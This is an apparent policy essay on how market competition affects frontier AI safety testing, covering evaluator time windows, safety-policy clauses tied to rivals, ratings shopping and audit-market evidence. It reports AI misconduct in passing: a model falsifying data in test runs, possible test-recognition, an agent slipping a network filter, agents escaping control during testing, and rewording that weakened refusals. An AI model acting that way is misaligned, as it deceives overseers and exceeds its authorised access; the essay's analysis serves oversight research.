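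*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) analyses how reputation can keep sellers honest when no outsider enforces the contract. A trusted firm can charge more than its costs, and it will keep its quality up as long as the future profits it would lose by cheating exceed what cheating would save today.

Frontier developers seem to fit this description. They sell to banks, hospitals and governments, which have lawyers and security departments and renew their contracts every year or so. Anthropic lists starting a "race to the top on safety" among its company values. In such a race, one developer adopts a visible precaution, customers and staff come to expect it, and rivals have to match it. Supporters can point to the companies' safety policies, which say what a developer will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic published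 the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

This sequence fits a race to the top, but there are other possible explanations. Governments were pressing the companies for such policies at the time, around summits in Britain and South Korea. A developer that copies its rivals' precautions may also copy their omissions. When OpenAI revised its policy in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

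Reputation also works only if customers find out that a lab has skipped a test. In the example of two labs and one safety test, a lab gained 46 by skipping the test. If customers were sure to discover this, the prospect of losing more than 46 in later profits would deter the lab. If they discover it one time in ten, the lab must stand to lose more than 460 to be deterred. Even when customers do find out, they will mostly punish faults that hurt them.

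*Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (Jin and Leslie, 2009) found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to keep clean, but that franchised branches tended to free-ride on the chain's reputation. Posted grades still improved hygiene significantly, and Jin and Leslie concluded that reputation may be a poor substitute for full information. AI developers also share a reputation, though more loosely. If the public blames "AI" for an accident, the careless developer bears only part of the reputational damage, and its careful rivals bear the rest.

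### Rival evaluators and the danger of a single test

The case that competition improves safety is stronger for evaluators than for developers, because nobody yet knows the best way to test a frontier model. Suppose a well-funded official test misses a certain fault 20% of the time, while three smaller evaluators each miss it 40% of the time. If the smaller evaluators use different methods and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the fault only 6.4% of the time, so together they will catch it more often than the official test does. A fault that the official test cannot detect will also get past it in every developer's model.

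Thurnherr and colleagues give reasons to expect private evaluators to try a variety of methods. Government agencies tend to be cautious with taxpayers' money and slow to build skills in a new field, while a start-up can try an unusual method that may fail. Several independent groups can also replicate one another's work, which is important in a young science. But private development brings less quality control and less public accountability.

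Another weakness of a single test is that developers learn to pass it. This can happen by accident, if the questions end up in the training data, or on purpose. Thurnherr and colleagues note that developers can train models to hide particular abilities or to aim for a particular score. SWE-bench Verified illustrates the risk of a whole industry relying on one test. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that frontier models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. It had also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct answers. By then, companies had long been competing on scores that partly reflected memorization and errors in the test.

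The calculation for three evaluators holds only if all three examine the model and all three results count. If the developer can choose just one, the test misses the fault 40% of the time, and evaluators can win business by being lenient, as happened among credit-rating agencies. To get the benefit of variety, someone other than the developer has to decide which evaluators examine which model, which is itself a form of insulation. A single testing body could also avoid some of the danger by keeping its questions secret, replacing them often and paying outside groups to attack its methods. For tests that need classified information, there may be no alternative to a single body, since only a few people can see the material.

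### Who would write the shared test

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries often seek out regulation because they can turn it to their own benefit. Economists now call this regulatory capture. Each firm has much more at stake in a rule than each member of the public does, so only the firms organise. They seek benefits such as subsidies, control over prices, and limits on new entrants and substitute products. Stigler cited the American board that licensed airlines, which had not admitted a new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

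A compulsory shared test for frontier models could benefit established developers in several ways. A $5 million test would cost a developer with revenue of $10 billion 0.05% of that revenue, but would cost one with revenue of $20 million 25%. The large developers also employ most of the people who know how to design such tests, so any body that writes one will ask for their advice, and they can sincerely recommend the procedures they already follow. Regular meetings between rivals about the test would also create opportunities for collusion.

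Developers of open-weight models have special reason to worry. These companies publish the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download it, run it and alter it. A closed developer can pass a safeguard test by using filters on its own servers, but an open-weight developer cannot make its users keep a filter switched on. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that tests for misuse of open-weight models should also be more thorough, because a criminal who can retrain the model has more ways to misuse it. This reasoning is sound, but it also suits companies that sell closed models. An official who hears it from them can't easily tell a safety argument from an attempt to keep out cheaper competition.

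Lawmakers can reduce this risk by applying a rule only above a certain level of capability, paying for small developers' tests with public money, and requiring the testing body to publish its methods and keep the companies it tests off its board. Voluntary testing also leaves entrants at a disadvantage. A well-known developer can rely on its reputation, while an unknown one has nothing to show a cautious buyer, so a certificate that buyers trust may be worth more to the newcomer. Whether it helps the newcomer depends on the price of the test and on who writes it. Stigler's theory is a reason to watch both closely, but it applies equally to the voluntary standards that large developers write for themselves.

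### The cost of waiting

For each week that evaluators spend testing a useful model, patients, programmers and scientists wait another week to use it. Some of these users work on safety themselves, for example by looking for software flaws before criminals find them. The two-lab example left out what users lose from the delay. The test in that example prevented an expected 84 of damage (8% of 1,050), so if users lose more than 84, society is better off without the test.

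This all-or-nothing comparison understates how much the length of the test matters. Suppose the first week of testing removes half of the avoidable risk, the second removes half of what is left, and so on. The first four weeks are then worth 42, 21, 10.5 and 5.25. If users lose 8 for each week of delay, evaluators should stop after three weeks. Requiring eight weeks would still be better than no testing, but requiring eleven would be worse.

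Regulators may err towards testing for too long, because people blame officials for accidents that a longer test might have prevented but seldom notice when benefits arrive late. The usual example is the American law of 1962 that required drug companies to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them. Other economists have disputed his figures.

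This is a good argument against long fixed delays, but it doesn't justify letting a developer in a race decide how long to wait. In the example, a lab that tests while its rival releases loses 50, but the rival gains that amount and users still have a model to use. The lab therefore counts a large loss from waiting that is not a loss to society, so it will want to stop testing too soon. Developers can also release a model to a limited group while testing continues, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol. This lets some users benefit early and exposes fewer people to an undiscovered fault.

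### Competing on results and competing on leniency

Most of these arguments defend competition between developers to produce a safer model, or between evaluators to find more faults. Neither kind of competition requires a developer to be able to choose an easy test. A developer whose model refuses only 66% of high-risk prompts, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, can improve its safeguards, which should raise the figure whoever does the testing. It can also raise the figure without changing the model by finding an evaluator with milder prompts. Insulation aims to prevent the latter, and can preserve or even strengthen the incentive to improve safeguards, because buyers have more reason to trust a score that the developer could not raise by choosing an easier test.

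Restaurants in Los Angeles competed for customers with their inspection grades, but the county chose the inspector and usually sent one at a random time. From July 1997, inspectors deducted a set number of points for each violation, such as five for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches. An owner unhappy with the result could pay $161 for another inspection, but only once a year. A government could also license several private verifiers of AI models and let them compete, provided that it checked their work closely enough to make leniency unprofitable.

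How evaluators report results affects how much developers compete on safety. After grade cards were introduced, restaurants' scores bunched at exactly 90. A restaurant gained nothing from scoring 91, so some may have aimed only for 90, the lowest A. A pass/fail certificate would give developers the same reason to stop at the minimum. Comparable scores would let a developer profit from doing better, but would also encourage it to train for whatever the evaluators measure.

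Jin and Leslie, however, thought it more plausible that inspectors had caused the bunching by overlooking a violation to spare a restaurant a B. These inspectors worked for the county, so they could not lose business to a more lenient colleague. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) also found widespread grade inflation in San Diego, another city with official grades. Taking away a developer's choice of evaluator removes one cause of leniency, but an evaluator who knows how much a bad grade will hurt the developer may still be reluctant to give one.

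## What release schedules have done to testing

### How much time evaluators get

The release date usually limits how much time an evaluator has with a model. SecureBio discloses when it had access to each model and whether a shortage of time affected its view of the risk. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before the public release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that window and then received only four, NPR reported. AEF-1, the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

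Outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice, according to Palisade's Dave Kasten, who expects the shortage of time to get worse. Even two weeks' notice leaves less than two weeks for testing, because the evaluator and the developer must still agree on terms and set up access.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, according to people familiar with the work, and one tester said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. Some testers of o3, which OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

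Automation probably explains some of the reduction. GPT-4's testers were also developing their methods as they worked, while evaluators now reuse question sets. But those sets cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of, and two months is about twice the 20 business days that evaluators now ask for.

Charnock and colleagues add that Anthropic gave outside evaluators about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The most recent testing period is also the longest of those listed here for 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio gained access to that model on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, and the model came out on November 17.

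| Model | Tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Testers who spoke to the Financial Times | 6 months |
| o3 | Some testers, according to the Financial Times | Less than a week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research and UK AISI | A week or less |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 6 weekdays |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | 4 business days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | 3 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | 15 weekdays, from first access to final report |

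Days of testing are a rough measure of effort. When Google gave outside groups several weeks with Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024, some worked on it full time and others for one to three days a week. The table also leaves out nearly all in-house testing. Still, SecureBio's three periods suggest that testing time hasn't shrunk steadily.

### What a short window does to a result

The simplest effect of a tight release schedule is that evaluators have time for fewer trials. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one Apollo task, a rate of 0.17%. An evaluator with time for only 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification, and one with time for 1,000 runs would still have had an 18% chance. As a rule of thumb, a clean result over n runs rules out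 only rates above about 3/n, so 100 clean runs leave open any rate up to about 3%.

Evaluators can sometimes make up for having fewer days by using more computers, since they can run many copies of an automated test at once. Apollo based its figure on 10,000 runs despite having only three days with the model, but it did not have time to find out whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the test. Charnock and colleagues suggest another partial remedy, showing evaluators the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs so that they need fewer samples for a reliable estimate.

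Drawing out what a model can do is harder to speed up. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, the model reasoned well about biology but sometimes made simple mistakes with its software tools, such as wrong indentation in a program it submitted. Such mistakes can lower the score without showing any gap in the model's knowledge of biology. An evaluator with more time could change the tools or instructions and rerun the task to see how much the score rose. Charnock and colleagues point out that extra time also guards against the opposite error, overstating a danger because the evaluator never checked a surprising result.

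Work by human experts is the hardest to compress. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours in total questioning two versions of GPT-5.5 by hand and found that rewording a request could weaken the model's refusals. SecureBio did not systematically test the safeguards against somebody determined to get around them, which left open the important question of whether they would hold. Its report does not attribute this omission to the short testing window, which would have allowed more than 22 hours of work. But a short window does force evaluators to leave something out.

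A longer testing window also gives the developer time to fix a fault and the evaluator time to check the fix. GPT-6.2 Astra was trained to refuse dangerous biology requests and had separate filters to block them. With the filters off, an early version rarely refused to help design genetic sequences that evade DNA-screening software, although previous models had refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix restored the model's own refusals as a backup if the filters failed.

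SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30, four days after gaining access. It received updated versions on November 6 and had another week before its final report. The preliminary findings probably included this fault. If so, a window like the one for GPT-6 Astra would have been long enough to find it but too short to check the repair. SecureBio tested the biology safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol only after the model's limited release, so some organisations were already using it when SecureBio found the weak refusals.

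Besides delaying release, longer windows require the developer's staff to supervise access for longer and leave more time for the model to change before it is released. OpenAI and SecureBio dealt with such changes by testing updated versions as they became available. Very short windows, however, waste other kinds of access. Charnock and colleagues note that there is little point in giving an evaluator hundreds of pages of internal results if it has no time to read them.

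Testing just before release cannot prevent harm that happens earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators inside the company while it is still building the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do the work itself, but the timing supports its argument. OpenAI was still testing the models involved, one of which had not reached the public, so a rule about the weeks before release would not have covered them.

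### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Competition can also affect what a developer must do after a bad test result. OpenAI's April 2025 safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, lets the company lower its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

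OpenAI reasons that its safeguards achieve less once criminals can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose its filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 60%. A patient criminal will use the rival's model, so strict filters at OpenAI mostly inconvenience honest users. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the clause would let OpenAI drop to 61% if it judged that the overall risk would hardly rise. A third developer with a similar clause could then compare itself with both, and the least careful developer would in effect set the standard for the others. The duty to announce any change is the most useful condition because it lets outsiders see this happening.

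That is the wording of April 2025. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face break-in.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It let Anthropic loosen this commitment substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. A revision in October 2024 extended the exception to cases where any other developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it might then lower its own requirements, but would acknowledge the risk and press the American government to regulate.

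Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. It promised instead to publish regular risk reports and a plan for safety work.

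Anthropic's argument matches the example of the two labs, in which the only lab that tests comes second and earns nothing. A promise to stop whatever rivals do is hard to keep, and a company may prefer dropping it openly to breaking it later. But the new version removes the promise when Anthropic lacks a significant lead, which is when it would matter most. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, when everyone's capability is public, the leader takes the most risk when its lead is small. Anthropic would also judge for itself whether its lead was significant.

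Neither company's rule shortens a test or changes its score. An evaluator could have 20 business days, find a serious danger and publish the finding in full, and the developer could still release the model because a rival had released something similar. Protecting the testing schedule from competition doesn't solve this problem. Someone other than the developer would need a say in how to act on the result.

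### Test set-ups that change between releases

Developers often change how they run a test from one model to the next, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has improved. SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, is again a well-documented example. Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4 it ran all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and switched off the model's extended reasoning. It switched reasoning back on for Claude Opus 4.6 and averaged the score over 25 attempts, then went back to five attempts for Opus 4.7.

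When rivals' scores are close, leaving out a few tasks might change which model leads. A model that solved 80% of the 477 tasks OpenAI used could score anywhere from 76.3% to 80.9% on the full set, depending on how it did on the missing 23.

Safety tests have the same problem. SecureBio could not tell from its test of dangerous biology prompts whether GPT-5.5 refused more reliably than GPT-5.4, because its refusal figure for GPT-5.4 included the effect of OpenAI's filters and its figure for GPT-5.5 did not. Switching off the filters was a reasonable way to examine the newer model itself.

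A developer can have a good reason to replace a test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra's training data might have included the material, so it built an internal version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. The new test was more informative than another perfect score would have been. But outsiders cannot easily repeat an internal test, and OpenAI ran it with a special form of access, Daybreak Blue, rather than the product's default settings.

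It is hard to know how much of this comes from competition. Developers may also change a set-up because the old one doesn't use a model's new abilities. A launch deadline can change a set-up too, without anyone intending to flatter the model. For example, a server fault might ruin several of ten planned runs and leave no time to repeat them. To remove doubt, a developer could run each new model under both the old and the new set-up for one release and publish both scores.

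### Pauses and withheld releases

In 2026 several developers also delayed work for safety reasons. OpenAI announced in August that, after the Hugging Face break-in, it had paused training aimed at new releases of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. On September 20, an agent in another training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models.

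Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did not come out until mid-November, so OpenAI apparently went several weeks without the newer product it had planned to sell.

Anthropic said on August 31 that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. By then, its models had reached other organisations' live systems during such evaluations. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

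These decisions are hard to reconcile with the simplest race models, in which a developer always skips a precaution if it can gain by doing so. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence against those models, because the company found a problem in an internal test and withheld the product before customers could use it. The training pauses are weaker evidence because they followed incidents that had already become public or harmed outsiders, at a time when governments were watching closely. Pausing may also put a developer at less of a disadvantage when rivals are pausing too, as one would expect from Askell and colleagues' analysis of cooperation.

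Some of the pauses also reduced testing. Anthropic halted evaluations because they had become dangerous, and OpenAI's September pause covered evaluation as well as training. Both decisions were probably wise, but a developer that stops testing for safety reasons also needs to delay its releases, or it will release the next model knowing less about it.

OpenAI has also moved some of its checks to an earlier stage. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an evaluation of the model's behaviour that can block even internal use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November with four outside evaluators for work inside the company. One of them, METR, will examine the model's behaviour and OpenAI's monitoring during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. This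 work could expose a problem while OpenAI still has time to change the model, unlike a test in the last week before launch.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the safety of its testing. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's allegation that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta blamed a company culture that he said puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state also alleges that OpenAI assured the public its controls were strict while ignoring or missing earlier signs that its agents were escaping.

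Bonta described the attack as one of 80 known incidents. That number comes from OpenAI, which told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A company that looks harder for such incidents will find more, so the count alone doesn't show that OpenAI was more careless than its rivals.

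OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack, its stronger safeguards, and a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on any of the claims when the state filed the suit.

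The suit seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, far too little to affect the schedule of a company with billions in revenue. But a court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those remedies could do much more than the penalties to discourage rushed releases.

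### Competition and other causes of haste

Even if California proves that OpenAI tested carelessly, it may not prove that competition was the reason. Every frontier developer has close rivals, so nobody can compare these testing periods with those of a similar company without rivals. A monopolist would also have investors to satisfy and expensive computers to pay for. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, gave NPR a different explanation for the rush. He said the companies hold all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms to evaluators, but a company with no rivals could do the same.

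SecureBio had four business days to test GPT-6 Astra and about three weeks to test GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly two months later. A drop in competition is unlikely to explain the extra time, because OpenAI still had strong rivals in November. The summer's incidents, public pressure, the problems with GPT-6.1 or a simpler schedule might explain it. One pair of releases is too little evidence to show which of these mattered, but it suggests that a developer can find more time for testing while still facing strong competition.

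Comparing many releases by the same developer would provide better evidence. If testing periods were regularly shorter when a rival was about to launch than when no launch was near, competition would be the likely cause. The comparison would require the planned and actual length of every test, including in-house tests, along with any staff objections and changes to the release date. Developers don't routinely publish such records. The Financial Times had to rely on people willing to talk, and SecureBio can disclose only its own part of the testing. The California case might make some of OpenAI's internal records public if it proceeds far enough.

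## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An evaluator with plenty of time may still go easy on a developer that chose it, pays it and will decide whether to hire it again. This arrangement is normal in other industries. Companies hire the accountants who audit them, and borrowers hire the agencies that rate their bonds. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

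### How payment bends findings without fraud

Evaluators make many small judgements that could honestly go either way. They decide how many prompts to try, whether an odd result deserves another day of work, and how to count an answer that is partly a refusal. Suppose a model refuses 120 of 200 dangerous requests, answers 60 and gives a vague reply to 20. An evaluator that counts the vague replies as answers will report a refusal rate of 60%, and one that counts them as refusals will report 70%. Both methods are defensible, but the developer will prefer to work with the second evaluator.

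The people making these choices may be biased without noticing it. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If that is right, hiring people of good character won't prevent the bias.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder whether it will keep getting work. An evaluator with ten equal clients risks a tenth of its income by annoying one of them. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so most evaluators could not replace a lost client. They are also small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people, including those at government institutes, work full-time on outside safety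 evaluation of frontier AI.

An auditor that sells the client other services has even more to lose. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. Andersen also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees, and it ignored signs of fraud.

### The best of three honest results

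Even if every evaluator is impartial and no score is falsified, a developer can get a flattering result by commissioning several evaluations and publishing only the highest score. Suppose a model's true safety score is 70 out of 100 and its customers want at least 75. Each evaluator is right on average, but results vary around the true score with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of them fall between 60 and 80. If the developer publishes the highest of three evaluations, the published score will average 78.5 and have a 67% chance of reaching 75, compared with 31% for a single evaluation.

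The effect depends on how much honest results vary. The table compares a model that is easy to test, where results have a standard deviation of 2 points, with one that is hard to test, where the standard deviation is 10. Both models have a true score of 70.

| Evaluations commissioned | Easy to test: average published score | Easy to test: chance of reaching 75 | Hard to test: average published score | Hard to test: chance of reaching 75 |
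|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 0.6% | 70.0 | 31% |
| 2 | 71.1 | 1.2% | 75.6 | 52% |
| 3 | 71.7 | 1.9% | 78.5 | 67% |
| 5 | 72.3 | 3.1% | 81.6 | 84% |

If the developer had to publish all three results for the hard-to-test model, the extra evaluations would help readers instead of misleading them. The average of the three would be unbiased and would reach 75 only 19% of the time.

*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) used this effect to explain why inflated credit ratings became a serious concern only around the financial crisis of 2008, although bond issuers had paid for their own ratings since the 1970s. Even before the crisis, an issuer could ask an agency for a private "shadow rating" and pay to make it official only if it liked the result.

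In their model, a rating equals the asset's true payoff plus random error, and a more complex asset is one whose ratings contain more error. Investors dislike uncertainty, so the price of the asset is

p = (E − ρVx)/r

where E is the payoff investors expect after seeing the published ratings, V is the variance that remains, ρ is their dislike of risk, x is the number of shares for sale and r is the return on a safe asset. Publishing a second rating reduces V, which raises the price. But if the second rating is lower than the first, publishing it also reduces E. The issuer therefore publishes both ratings when they are close and hides the lower one when they are far apart.

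Developers face the same choice with safety scores. Suppose buyers pay 1 for each point of the average score they see, plus 3 if they see two scores instead of one. A developer with scores of 72 and 70 earns 74 by publishing both and 72 by publishing only the higher one, so it publishes both. With scores of 80 and 62, it would again earn 74 by publishing both, but 80 by hiding the lower one. Publishing both earns more only if the scores are less than 6 points apart, which happens 97% of the time for the easy-to-test model and 33% of the time for the hard-to-test one.

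Skreta and Veldkamp found that issuers gain from shopping for ratings only once their products pass a certain level of complexity. Complex products were becoming more common in the bond market, where sales of one type, the structured-finance collateralised debt obligation, rose from less than $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006. Skreta and Veldkamp describe this rise in complexity as triggering a previously dormant incentive to shop. Shopping can also encourage complexity, since an issuer that plans to publish only its best rating may want its ratings to vary more.

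The bias misleads only buyers who don't know about it. A buyer who knew that every developer published the best of three results could subtract 8.5 points from each score. But a developer that had commissioned only one evaluation would then look 8.5 points worse than it was, and would have to start commissioning several too. In practice, buyers seldom know how many evaluations a developer commissioned. According to Skreta and Veldkamp, investors largely ignore ratings when assets are very complex, so issuers have less reason to pay for them.

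Frontier models are probably hard to test in this sense, because results depend so much on an evaluator's prompts and tools. If so, adding more evaluators could make published results less reliable. Skreta and Veldkamp reached the same conclusion about rating agencies, because each additional agency gives the issuer another rating to choose from. They found that investors who paid for ratings themselves would not shop for favorable ones, since they want the truth. But each investor would rather read somebody else's rating than buy one, so the market could collapse. Rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers in the early 1970s, which observers attribute to the spread of photocopiers.

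In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009) model rating agencies that can inflate their ratings. An agency gains by doing so if the extra business is worth more than the expected loss from damage to its reputation. For example, suppose a generous rating wins a contract worth 5, but there is a 10% chance that a later default exposes the agency and costs it 40 in lost business. The agency gains 5 and expects to lose 4. Bolton and colleagues found that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings in a boom, when defaults that would damage their reputations are rarer and more investors take ratings at face value. An AI evaluator that plays down the chance of a rare disaster is also unlikely to be caught, because the disaster will probably not happen while people still remember the report.

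Bolton and colleagues found that two agencies can serve investors worse than one, even when both follow the same rating policy, because issuers can shop between them. They proposed that agencies charge before giving any opinion, that every rating become public and that a regulator oversee the methods. Payment in advance, which the big agencies accepted in a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, stops an agency from earning more for good news. Compulsory publication stops an issuer from hiding bad ratings. However, even with both rules in place, an agency still wants the issuer to come back next year.

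### Evidence from bonds and car exhausts

Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), studied the growth of Fitch, a third agency in a market that Moody's and S&P had long dominated. Fitch's market share grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare how Moody's and S&P rated companies where Fitch was strong and where it was weak. As Fitch's share rose, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Their ratings also matched the bonds' market yields less closely and predicted defaults less well. These last two findings matter because higher ratings alone might have meant that the companies had become safer.

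But Fitch did not pick its industries at random. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, argued that other differences between industries explained both Fitch's success and the higher ratings. Once they accounted for those differences, they found no sign that competition had inflated ratings, so the case is weaker evidence than it first appears.

Duflo and colleagues cite more direct evidence on who pays from Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency charged issuers and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

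*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 private facilities in New York State. Drivers choose where to take their cars, and most want a pass. The state restricts the price of a test, so a facility can't easily win customers by charging less. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. New facilities seemed to use leniency to enter the market.

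Areas with many testing facilities may differ in other ways from areas with few, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. But facilities lost customers after failing their vehicles, which is direct evidence of the pressure on them. The facilities were lenient even though a machine takes the measurement and the law sets the limit, and an AI safety evaluation leaves far more to judgement. On the other hand, a garage's leniency is almost invisible, while an AI evaluator may publish its methods under its own name for other specialists to criticise.

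The finding about new facilities may become more relevant as the AI testing business grows. Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures how well models do industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC. A young evaluator that needs its first large client has the same reason to be lenient as a new garage. It might also try to build a reputation by finding what others missed, and which strategy works better will depend on who hires it.

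### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of a remedy took place in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996 many of its most polluting plants have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chooses and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the plant's pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

The rules already included safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for filing a false report. But hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 for an audit. Auditors and plants told Duflo and colleagues that a report could cost as little as 10,000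 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for 233 plants, chosen at random, and left it unchanged for 240 others. The experiment ran for two years, 2009 and 2010. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not dismiss it.
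- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

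Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for suspended particulate matter, a form of air pollution, and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The repeat readings put only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Auditors seem to have made up readings that were low enough to pass but not so low that they would attract attention.

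Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still put 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, while 14% of repeat readings fell there.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more violations at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

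About six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This pattern probably arose because the regulator seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for a reading slightly over the limit, but did so more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction, because a few control plants had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, although they had evidence that the readings were genuine.

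They estimate the gross cost of the new system at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

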